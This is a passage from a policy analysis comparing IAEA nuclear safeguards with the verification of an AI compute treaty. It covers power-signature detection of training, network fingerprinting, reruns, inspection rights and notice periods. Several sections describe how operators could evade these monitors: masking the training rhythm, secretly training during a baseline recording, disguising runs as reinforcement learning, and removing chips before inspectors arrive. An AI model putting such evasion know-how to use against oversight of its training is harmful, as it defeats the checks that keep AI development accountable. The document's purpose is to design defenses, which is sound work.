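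Iran blamed the higher enrichment on unintended fluctuations, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2023), an American research group. A cascade can briefly produce higher enrichment while operators adjust the flow. The IAEA later called this explanation "not inconsistent" with its data, according to Iran Watch's *International Atomic Energy Agency Reports Seen by AP*. The agency also installed an enrichment monitor at Fordow for the first time. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said this would help inspectors detect changes more quickly (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief*).

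The New Arab's *Iran has uranium particles enriched to nearly bomb grade* reports that the agency, in its confidential report, cited the episode as evidence that it could detect changes in a plant's operation in good time. The claim is fair, since inspectors noticed the changed configuration on a visit and samples then showed how far the enrichment had gone. But the particles, though clear physical evidence, couldn't show how much uranium had reached that level or whether anyone had intended it. The Associated Press noted that the report gave no sign of a stockpile enriched above 60 percent. The question that remained took months of discussion to settle.

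### What a computation leaves behind

Every laboratory would interpret a uranium particle enriched to 83.7 percent the same way, and the particle can remain on a surface for years. By contrast, a chip that has just finished a forbidden training run is physically almost identical to one used to answer customers' questions, and it loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

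Inspectors at a data center would therefore depend on the operator's records and on what instruments captured while a computation ran. They couldn't sample an unrecorded computation later. They would also have to interpret the evidence to tell training from inference, because both consist of much the same multiplications and additions.

Inspectors can most easily establish whether the chips are on. During training, a data center runs near its full power for days or months. When its chips fall idle, its power can drop within seconds to between 20 and 25 percent of the maximum, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the problems that data centers cause for electricity networks. Chips that are switched off draw almost no power. A simple electricity meter can therefore distinguish a working hall from one that is idle or switched off, but it can't show whether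 the work is forbidden.

### The rhythm of training

Faster power measurements reveal more about whether a site is running training or inference. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips all pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Power use during inference is less regular because customers' requests arrive at random times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which training left only about 3 percent of a cloud data center's power capacity to spare, because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21 percent.

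*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm with a meter on a site's power supply. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the method uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes when the operator did nothing to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

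They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle had much success. Its most effective form hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught 87 percent of such runs over a full day. In a small experiment, varying the cycles also meant that training needed 93 percent more computing to get the same result. At that rate, a run that normally takes 32,000 chips for 90 days would need about 62,000 chips for the same period.

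These results depend on simulated data centers, and Kimpson and colleagues built their own simulation of inference, which has not yet been compared with real measurements. An operator could also smooth out the rhythm by putting batteries between the chips and the meter, and some operators might install batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors could respond by placing meters on both sides of the batteries. A greater difficulty is that the method detects a regular schedule, not training itself, and some lawful work has a similar rhythm, such as running a model on a large batch of documents.

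### Listening to a single chip

A sensor on each chip's power cable gives a more detailed signal. In 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp built software that distinguished AI training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, using such a sensor. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent the same year with readings from the chips. Accuracy fell sharply against some disguises that the software had not been trained on, in one case to 43 percent.

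Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, in which inspectors would record the permitted work first and then raise an alarm whenever the signal looked different, so they wouldn't need to anticipate every disguise. The experiment used more than 23 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. The permitted work was inference and idling. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among the inference, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

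It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause, and nobody has shown how well that works. The model in the experiment was also thousands of times smaller than the most advanced models.

The method's greater weakness is the initial recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Like the first inventory of chips, this recording is the basis for every later check. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can fail without any sign. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the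 alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one kind of hidden training. A routine test would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor still caught almost all undisguised training.

### Traffic in and out

Inspectors could also gather evidence from a data center's network. They could tap the cables between chips, where ordinary training moves far more data than inference does. They could also monitor the cables that leave the building, which are fewer and easier to control.

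*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device on an AI cluster's outgoing cables that computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The inspectors store the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors then pick some hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

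The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic passes through the site.

An operator might try to smuggle information out in the timing of messages or in technical fields that nobody reads. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers, which the operator and the inspectors generate together so that neither can choose them. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the cable so that each side can check what the other receives, without both having to trust the same processor. The device is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

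The device prevents the results of forbidden training from leaving unnoticed over the network, but it doesn't prevent the training itself. Someone could still carry the results out of the building by hand. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The method therefore also needs guards at the doors, and inspectors would have to make sure that the building has no hidden transmitter.

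### Snapshots and reruns

Developers save snapshots of a model's weights during long training runs so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. Inspectors could check a declared run by choosing two consecutive snapshots, repeating the training from the first with the declared data and code, and seeing whether the result matches the second. They could check declared inference by giving the same model the same questions and comparing its answers with the originals.

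The answers may differ slightly even if the operator is honest. Chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, mentions a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard University that overcomes this problem for inference. A dishonest operator might also invent data and code that lead convincingly from one snapshot to the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

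Reruns can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that it is all the work the chips did. An operator who deletes every snapshot of a secret run leaves nothing to rerun. Baker and colleagues would therefore estimate from power and other measurements how much computing the site could have done, and subtract what the declared work required:

computing unaccounted for = estimated total − declared work

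This is a material balance for operations, and as at a plutonium plant, an operator can hide a violation inside the measurement error. Inspectors can count chips exactly, but they have to measure how much computing the chips do. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A 5 percent error in inspectors' estimate of that total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for fifteen training runs of 10^24 FLOP. To notice a single run of that size, they would need to reduce the error to about a third of one percent. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that energy use puts only a weak limit on how much computing a dishonest operator could have done.

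The balance is better at detecting larger violations. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use about a third of the site's computing for the quarter, which would be hard to pass off as measurement error. Agreements with high limits are therefore much easier to verify at declared sites than agreements with low ones.

### Six layers and their readiness

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They consider uses that involve thousands of chips for several months. The table also gives the state of each method at the end of 2026.

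| Layer | Main weakness | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips that log their work | The manufacturer or owner might tamper with them | Basic features exist, but reliable metering needs years of development |
| Network taps | Hard to match traffic with declared work; the strongest versions need new hardware | Designs |
| Power meters and other external sensors, combined with reruns | Measurement error and disguised work | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
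| Whistleblower programs | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Available now |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie successfully | Available now |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use now |

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. But they expect operators to be able to evade the three technical layers until research advances. The three layers that rely on people are ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. A secret training run at a declared site might need only a few dozen people, whereas a secret enrichment program needs a large industrial workforce. But engineers who weren't part of the plan might notice thousands of chips running work they couldn't identify.

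*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rated 20 technical methods and found that those most necessary for a treaty were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, and software can classify workloads with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then about four more years to become common. The H100 already has counters, but its owner can access them through the chip's internal software, so they offer little protection against a hostile government.

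Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, instead of equipment that nobody can tamper with. This is easier, but inspectors would still have to learn of the tampering before a forbidden run finished. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a blog post by Amodo, an engineering company that develops such tools.

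Sensors and reruns could also expose a company's models and methods. One protection is confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts its work and proves which program it is running without revealing the data. Some recent Nvidia chips can do this, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as generally unsuitable for the largest models and weak against physical attacks. Zero-knowledge proofs would let an operator prove mathematically that a computation was correct without disclosing its contents. Producing these proofs has long been far slower than the computation itself, though the gap is closing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a sealed evaluation environment that checks the operator's data by repeated recomputation and releases only an answer in an agreed format. Companies may find power meters easier to accept because they reveal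 so little detail. Like managed access, these methods are meant to give inspectors their answer without showing them protected secrets.

### Reinforcement learning

Many of these methods try to distinguish training from inference. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows people to keep using existing models, so inspectors must first establish whether chips are running an old model or training a new one. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because much of it is inference.

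Developers can divide this work between two groups of chips. The first runs the current model to produce attempts at the training tasks. The second uses the scores of those attempts to update the weights, then sends the new weights back to the first. The first group may contain most of the chips, but it only runs inference. Kimpson and colleagues counted a period as training only if it contained at least one complete update of the weights, which the first group never performs. They also tested only training in which all the chips work in step, so the rhythm they looked for may be missing here.

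Suppose producing attempts takes 80 percent of the computing in a reinforcement learning run. A run of 10^23 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of an existing model, would then need only 2 × 10^22 FLOP for the updates. Six or seven H100s could perform them in 90 days. Inspectors would be looking for the equivalent of one server in a hall where the other servers were being used as declared.

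Inspectors could instead look for changes in the model. A company that serves customers can use the same weights for weeks, but reinforcement learning keeps replacing them. An agreement could require operators to register the weights of every model they serve, and inspectors could then rerun a sample of questions on the registered weights. If the answers didn't match, someone had changed the model. Participants at the AViD workshop thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. Such proof also has commercial value because it would reveal tampering. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype.

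This check would probably miss the first few training updates, which might change the model's answers no more than rounding does, but the differences should grow as training continues. It also covers only the answers that inspectors can sample. An operator could serve customers with the registered model while running reinforcement learning on other chips in the same hall and calling it internal testing. Traffic records would show that those chips produced a lot of text that never left the building, but they would show the same for lawful testing or for AI agents writing software for the company. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need a record of the work done on every chip, which is the least ready part of the system.

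An enrichment plant that makes uranium for weapons eventually produces gas that is more enriched than any fuel it has declared. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent threshold, because the thousandth update involves the same kinds of calculation as the first. A model may become dangerous somewhere in between without any change in how the chips behave.

### Switching the chips off

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows inspectors to use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and reruns of declared work. If these can't provide enough assurance that nobody is using the chips for forbidden work, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must continually verify that they stay off.

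Checking that a data hall is shut down is much easier than checking what a working hall is used for. A hidden group of 320 H100s draws about 400 kilowatts. That is easy to overlook in a working hall with 100,000 H100s, where it makes up about 0.3 percent of a load of nearly 130 megawatts, but it would be obvious in a hall that should be shut down. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any data or model, so the problem of protecting secrets would mostly disappear.

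Shutting down chips that are hard to inspect would end every lawful service they provide. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a state may keep running a plant that the IAEA finds hard to inspect. If governments had applied Article VII strictly at the end of 2026, they might have had to shut down much of the ordinary AI use that the draft is meant to preserve. Scher and colleagues would try to avoid this by initially giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

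Article VII also permits the less drastic measure of slowing the connections between chips. Slow links would hinder ordinary large-scale training but leave much inference possible, because a company can often serve a model from a single server or rack. They would be less effective against training methods that rarely exchange data, or against reinforcement learning, in which the chips producing attempts hardly need to communicate with each other.

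Chips that are switched off remain ready for use. If a government expelled the inspectors and restored the power, a large site could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within hours. A state that seized its spent reactor fuel would need at least a month to make bomb parts from it, which gives other governments time to respond. An agreement could give governments some of that time by requiring operators to remove the network switches or the large transformers and store them in another country. Replacing a large transformer often takes more than a year.

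## Inspecting beyond the declared sites

None of the checks described so far covers a building that a state has left off its list. The IAEA's main right to visit such places comes from the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors enter certain kinds of places at a day's notice and gives them a much narrower right to take samples elsewhere. Many people wrongly believe that it lets inspectors go anywhere at any time.

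### What the Protocol adds to a declaration

Much of the Protocol's model text covers information that states must provide, because inspectors who know how a country's nuclear industry fits together are more likely to notice when something is missing (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A state must describe its government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must report the scale of work at factories that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges. It must also list its uranium mines, set out its nuclear plans for the next ten years, and supply a map of each nuclear site that explains what every building is for. The map requirement would have made Iraq account for the three-quarters of Tuwaitha that inspectors never saw.

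Every quarter, the state reports its exports of listed equipment and their destinations. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery, so a false report would go undetected only if both governments lied. Most of the other information is due within 180 days of the Protocol taking effect, with updates each May.

Governments have a weaker duty to report private research. They need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain radioactive waste. Basic science is exempt.

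### Where inspectors may go

Visits under the Protocol are called complementary access, and the grounds for them depend on the location. Inspectors may ask to see any building on a nuclear site, as well as mines and declared stocks of uranium outside the normal accounts, without giving evidence of wrongdoing. To visit a research laboratory or an equipment factory, they must have a question about the state's declaration or have found an inconsistency in it.

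Inspectors also need such a question to visit anywhere else in the country, and at first they may only take environmental samples, such as soil, water or surface swabs. If the samples don't settle the matter, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them without delay, at a neighboring location or by other means.

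The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. Two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, is enough when inspectors are already on a nuclear site for other work and want to see another building there. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors but not delay them. Before asking for access to resolve a question, the agency must let the state explain, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit.

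Depending on the place, inspectors may also count items, attach seals, and examine production and shipping records. The text doesn't mention interviewing staff, taking photographs or copying documents.

The agency is not allowed to "mechanistically or systematically" verify the additional information. It chooses places to visit instead of checking every laboratory and factory on the list. This keeps the wider declaration from becoming a second system of material accountancy that covers ordinary industry.

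A state may also ask for managed access, which lets inspectors check a place without seeing protected information. The state might cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors to a set route. It can ask for this to protect commercial secrets, to maintain safety or physical security, or to avoid spreading weapons knowledge. But the arrangements must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

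Iran shows both the value of these visits and their limits. Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors using complementary access in 2019 and 2020 had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations. One was a warehouse compound in Tehran's Turquzabad district, where particles remained even though someone had removed containers the year before inspectors came. The 24-hour notice period did not help inspectors at the other two locations while Iran refused them access, from January 2020 until late that summer.

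### Routine visits, special inspections and the 24 days

Four different rights of access are easily confused.

| Kind of access | Where | Grounds | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine inspection | Agreed points in declared facilities | None needed | Usually one week's notice, or 24 hours for the most sensitive material; some visits are unannounced |
| Complementary access | Nuclear sites and other declared places; elsewhere for samples | Depends on the place | 24 hours' notice, or two on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
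| Special inspection | Potentially anywhere in the state | The agency finds the state's information inadequate | After consultation, with no fixed period |
| 2015 Iran procedure | Undeclared places in Iran | A specific concern that Iran's explanations had not resolved | Up to 24 days from the request for access |

The only inspections without any notice are therefore routine ones, at places the state has already declared.

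Special inspections have the widest reach, but the IAEA has hardly ever used them. In 1992, a new Romanian government invited the agency to carry one out to expose what its predecessor had done. The following year, the agency demanded one at two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Syria, inspectors visited the remains of the suspected reactor once, in 2008, with the government's permission. Syria then refused a second visit and access to three other places, but the agency never requested a special inspection. It reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 based on the evidence it had.

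A request for a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, so it is politically difficult for the agency to make and easy for a government to treat as an insult. Under the Protocol, inspectors make many visits to countries they don't suspect of anything. Baker finds that, partly for this reason, investigating undeclared sites is politically much easier under the Protocol and much more common.

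The 24-day procedure was part of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. It applied only when Iran and the agency disagreed about access, though critics often said it gave Iran 24 days' notice instead of 24 hours. The two sides had 14 days from the agency's request to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the European Union, Britain, France and Germany could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. The deal was stricter than the Protocol in this respect, because the Protocol has no such deadline.

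Critics also pointed out that 24 days is enough time to remove computers or a small workshop. Uranium is much harder to hide in that time. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months while it refitted the building, and the samples still contained enriched uranium. A slow procedure was workable under the Iran deal because the most important evidence would still be there at the end.

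### States that accept something less

By the end of 2025, an Additional Protocol was in force in 144 states and in Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Twelve more states had signed one but not brought it into force, including Iran, which applied its Protocol voluntarily from 2016 to 2021. The European Union reports that Guinea and Somalia each brought an Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force in 2026, which makes 140 states with both. Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, have not signed a Protocol, nor have Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia.

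The five recognized weapon states each chose which parts of the model protocol to accept. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021), an American nonprofit, notes that their protocols and India's differ significantly from the model. The American protocol lets the government exclude any place or information connected with activities of direct national security significance.

Saudi Arabia plans to accept a timetable close to the Protocol's but a narrower scope. In July 2026 it reached an agreement with the United States that would let it enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's head called the Protocol the "ideal setup" but expected the agency to get very similar powers over enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion, the step before enrichment.

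By November the text had gone to the IAEA's board, but American lawmakers had not yet approved the wider agreement. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* quotes the text, which would let inspectors enter any place on a "covered site" with two hours' notice if they were already on a covered site, and 24 hours' notice otherwise. Saudi Arabia would also promise to enrich and reprocess only at covered sites. Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory". He was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States not to oppose him.

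The notice periods match the Protocol's, but inspectors could not use them to check the promise itself. The agency would need Saudi permission or a special inspection to visit a suspicious building outside the covered sites. A government could make the same offer for AI, giving inspectors very fast access to its declared data centers and no access anywhere else. This would help inspectors check for misuse at those data centers, but it would not meet the fifth premise.

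### Declaring the industry around the chips

An AI agreement would need its own version of the wider declaration. The table pairs the Protocol's main duties with possible counterparts.

| The Protocol | For AI data centers |
| --- | --- |
| Exports of listed equipment, confirmed by the importer | Sales and transfers of AI chips, confirmed by the buyer |
| Factories that make centrifuge parts and similar equipment | Plants that assemble AI servers, fast network switches and high-bandwidth memory |
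| Every building on a nuclear site | Every building that shares a declared data center's power supply or private network |
| Activities near a site that may be connected with it | Power connections above a set size |
| Fuel-cycle research | Teams and projects developing large-scale training |
| Nuclear plans for ten years | Data centers planned or under construction |

The Protocol's timetable would be much too slow for chip sales. Export reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the IAEA might not learn of a shipment on 1 January until 30 May. A buyer who plugged in the chips on arrival could have finished a 90-day training run two months before that report. Sellers should report within days, and buyers should confirm both the delivery and the place of installation.

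Deciding which power connections to declare requires a compromise over size. Ten megawatts can supply about 7,800 H100s, and most countries could list connections that large fairly easily. But a cluster of 320 chips needs only about 400 kilowatts, which a big supermarket might also use. A threshold low enough to include that cluster would fill the declaration with shops, hospitals and factories.

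The clause on research would have to be stronger than the Protocol's. Governments have traditionally directed most sensitive nuclear research, so a weak duty to report private work leaves a small gap. But private companies do most of the research on the largest AI models, so the same wording would leave out nearly all of it. National law would have to require companies to report their projects to the government. The declaration could give each project's location, purpose and team size without naming its members, since the Protocol doesn't ask for a list of nuclear scientists either. The exemption for basic science would still be hard to apply, because a theoretical improvement in training can reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

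### When a visit would be justified

Inspectors should be able to choose a place at random within a declared data center or the buildings connected with it, and visit without giving a reason. The clause should say so explicitly, because an operator might otherwise argue that random sampling breaks a rule against systematic verification. That rule makes sense for the supporting declarations, since nobody needs to inspect every office with a large power supply, but not for the chips, which inspectors have to sample systematically.

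A discrepancy would trigger an inspection of a server factory, a chip distributor or a site with a large power connection. For example, a manufacturer might report shipping 4,000 chips to a country whose buyers had confirmed only 3,000. The state would get a chance to explain before the inspection, unless the delay would let someone move the chips.

For all other places, governments would have to grant inspectors more access under an AI agreement than they have under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA can accept a right that begins with sampling because a swab from a doorway may show what happened inside years ago. The nearest AI equivalents are a meter on the power line or a thermal camera pointed at the roof, which can detect a large cluster in operation but not chips that are switched off. Inspectors with a specific, written question would therefore need a right to enter.

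### How much notice is safe

An operator can stop a training run in seconds. If the stored data is encrypted, destroying the key makes it unreadable almost as fast. No practical notice period is short enough for inspectors to catch the computation in progress, so short-notice inspections help them check only the hardware.

The chips take longer to remove. An ordinary server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Suppose two people need half an hour to disconnect and load one server, and the operator has 20 two-person teams.

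| H100s | Servers | Weight | Time to remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 320 | 40 | 5 tonnes | 1 hour |
| 4,000 | 500 | 65 tonnes | 12.5 hours |
| 32,000 | 4,000 | 520 tonnes | 100 hours |

The Protocol's 24 hours would be short enough for the largest cluster but not for the other two. Even two hours would be too long for 320 chips. These times are rough, and newer equipment may be faster to remove because movers can roll out a rack of 72 chips in one piece. The Iran deal's 24 days would let an operator empty any of these sites and install the chips somewhere else.

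A better rule would ban removing anything from a site before inspectors go in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and monitoring of departing vehicles begins while the two sides are still arranging access. In an AI agreement, notice of an inspection could take effect when inspectors arrive at the gate. From then on, the operator could not remove equipment or delete logs, and inspectors would watch the exits and enter within two hours. A standing panel would have to settle any disagreement about access within a day, while inspectors continued to watch the exits.

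Governments might find that hard to accept. No country used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to demand an inspection in its first 25 years, which suggests that governments may never use a right reserved for accusations. Frequent random visits would make it easier to request an inspection when inspectors were suspicious.

Two hours' notice would also work only if inspectors were already in the country. The Protocol gives a state three months to reject a proposed inspector and up to a month to issue a visa, which must allow repeated entry for at least a year. An AI agency would have to settle inspector approvals and visas in advance and station inspectors near the main clusters. It should also drop the rule limiting access to working hours, because data centers run all night.

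### What inspectors may take away

Nuclear inspectors can leave with a cotton swab because it contains no trade secrets. But a copy of a data center's storage might contain the company's most valuable possession, so the clause would need precise limits for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Inspectors may take | They may not take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Chip labels, racks, power panels, room layouts | Screens, whiteboards, the inside of unreleased hardware |
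| Samples | Power readings; chips for testing, after the operator has removed any stored data | Drives with data on them |
| Copies | Delivery notes, electricity bills, maintenance records, hashes of logs | Model weights, code, training data, customers' files |
| Interviews | Answers about equipment and its uses | Details of training methods |

The Protocol's list does not include interviews, but they would matter more here because the chips retain so little evidence. The operator's staff could take the photographs under the inspectors' direction, and both sides could review them before anyone left.

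### A visit to a warehouse

Suppose inspectors learn that a warehouse has a five-megawatt power connection, enough for about 4,000 H100s, and that the state has declared no chips there. The building might instead be a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine. If the agency followed the Protocol's ordinary procedure, it would ask for an explanation and then give a day's notice before inspecting, but the owner could remove 4,000 chips in half that time.

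Under the stricter clause, inspectors would deliver the notice at the gate. In the next two hours, the 20 pairs of workers could unplug 80 servers and load them onto trucks, but the trucks could not leave without an inspection.

Once inside, inspectors would follow the heavy power cables from the transformer. If the cables led to refrigeration units, the inspection might end within an hour. If they led to racks, inspectors would count the chips and read their serial numbers. They wouldn't need to know what the chips had been computing, because keeping that many undeclared would itself break the agreement.

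Managed access works well here. A drug company that shared the warehouse could cover its products and papers, since the inspectors only want to know whether the building contains more chips than the limit. They could inspect every room with enough power to run a cluster and leave the rest covered.

Chips in storage would be harder to find. If 40 of the warehouse's 5,000 pallets each held one server, inspectors would have to open about 290 pallets at random for a 90 percent chance of finding a server. A mobile X-ray scanner would make this quicker and reveal less about the other companies' goods.

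Inspectors who arrived after the owner had emptied the warehouse would find a transformer, cooling pipes and perhaps marks on the floor where racks had stood. These would justify more questions but prove little, because a cryptocurrency mine leaves much the same things behind. An empty data hall has no residue like the particles at Turquzabad, so inspectors must visit while the chips are still in the building.

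### A visit to a data center with rival tenants

Suppose two competing AI companies rent separate halls in a declared building. One has declared 8,000 H100s, which should draw about 10 megawatts at most, but a meter shows 13. The extra power could be going to inefficient cooling or to as many as 2,400 undeclared chips.

The Protocol lets a state say in advance which places may need managed access. The landlord and tenants could use that right to agree on a plan long before any visit. The plan would set a route that avoids the other company's hall, list the cabinets that need covers, ban phones and personal electronics, and keep former employees of competitors off the inspection team. Inspectors could then count the racks, test a random sample of chips and measure the current to each row. The current measurements would show whether the extra power went to computing or to cooling.

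Baker notes that companies may object to having inspectors near sensitive information, but that states accepted this risk at nuclear facilities. The risk from letting inspectors look around may be smaller at a data center. The shape of a centrifuge is secret, so an inspector can learn something valuable just by seeing one. Most data center racks hold equipment that anyone with enough money can buy, and the secrets are in files, which an inspector can't read by looking at the racks. Barring inspectors from connecting anything to the computers would therefore protect the models, though companies with their own chip designs or unusual networks would also need to cover some hardware.

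The inspectors' instruments are a greater concern, because a sensitive recording of power use can reveal more than the inspectors need. The operator could keep an identical set of instruments to examine, and all recordings could stay in a sealed room on the site. Only the count and an answer in an agreed form would leave.

If the count came to 8,000 and inspectors suspected the company had used them for a forbidden training run, the visit would achieve much less. Inspectors could secure the surviving logs, but checking what the company had computed would still require workload verification. Managed access can hide details that are irrelevant to the inspectors' question, but when the question is about the computation, the details they need are the ones the company wants to keep secret.

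Private ownership complicates the notice period. When the IAEA seeks complementary access in the United States, the government must notify the owner or operator in writing, according to the legal text published by Counsel Stack, and may post the notice at the site if it cannot deliver it. The Code of Federal Regulations describes an advance team from the Commerce Department that can help the company identify information protected by arms-export rules or for national security reasons before the inspectors arrive. If the owner doesn't consent, the government needs a warrant. These steps may be feasible with 24 hours' notice, but not with two hours'. An AI agreement could address this by making consent to inspection a condition of buying large numbers of chips or obtaining a large power connection, and by having tenants prepare their managed access plans in advance.

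### Military sites

The Protocol doesn't exempt military bases in states that accept the model text, but inspectors' access to the bases depends on what those governments will allow. In 2015 Iran let its own technicians take samples at the Parchin military complex while the IAEA watched through cameras. Critics objected to letting a country under suspicion collect the evidence. The samples still contained two particles of uranium that appeared to be man-made. The arrangement could work because the IAEA analyzed the samples itself and the technicians could not see what particles were on them.

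Inspectors could count the chips in a military data center while the racks stay covered, with only the chips' labels visible. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Under a later treaty, American and Russian inspectors similarly counted covered warheads on each other's missiles. Counting chips would reveal something about a country's military strength, as counting warheads did.

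Inspectors who saw only covered racks could not tell what the chips were doing. A government would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors rerun intelligence work or examine a military model, even in a sealed facility. It could allow a meter on the power line outside the fence, but that would show only that the chips were running. An exclusion like the one in the American protocol would prevent inspectors from even counting the chips, and a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to put its cluster on a military base. To limit this gap, an agreement could cap the total number of chips each state keeps at military sites and require it to let inspectors count them with the racks covered.

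## Finding secret sites

Inspectors can use a right of entry only if they know which building to inspect. The IAEA has no reliable way of its own to find a secret nuclear facility. It checks everything it learns about a country for contradictions and relies on foreign intelligence services for many of its leads. An agency inspecting AI data centers would start from much the same position.

### Judging a whole state

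Until 1991 the agency published almost the same statement every year. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) quotes the 1990 statement, which found it "reasonable to conclude" that nuclear material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use. This narrow wording was accurate even while Iraq was building its secret program, because most of the program's material had never been under safeguards. In the next year's statement, the agency admitted that a state could break its agreement without the agency noticing, particularly at undeclared facilities.

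The agency now follows the state-level concept, which a report by the IAEA (2014) defines as considering a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the scope of its safeguards agreement. According to Krawec, analysts combine the state's declarations and any voluntary reports with inspectors' measurements and other findings from their visits. They also use news, scientific journals, the agency's own databases and information from other governments.

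About once a year, analysts compare all of this and look for contradictions. In an example Baker gives, Iran told the agency that a suspected location had been inactive during a certain period, but commercial satellite images showed activity there.

For AI, analysts could compare a state's list of data centers with chip sales, meter readings and satellite images of new electrical substations. If a state declared 50 large data centers but its grid companies had built 60 connections of that size, it would have to explain the other ten. The method is weak against a state that controls all these sources and falsifies them consistently, so analysts also need some information the state can't alter, such as a foreign manufacturer's sales records.

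### What "no indication" is worth

The IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", for a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must first complete its evaluation and have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or of undeclared material or activities elsewhere.

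The evaluation can take many years. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for Morocco in 2024, thirteen years after the country's Protocol took effect. The European Union reports that for 2025, 75 states had the conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. Ukraine again did not receive the conclusion, through no fault of its own, because the agency couldn't verify some of the material Ukraine had declared.

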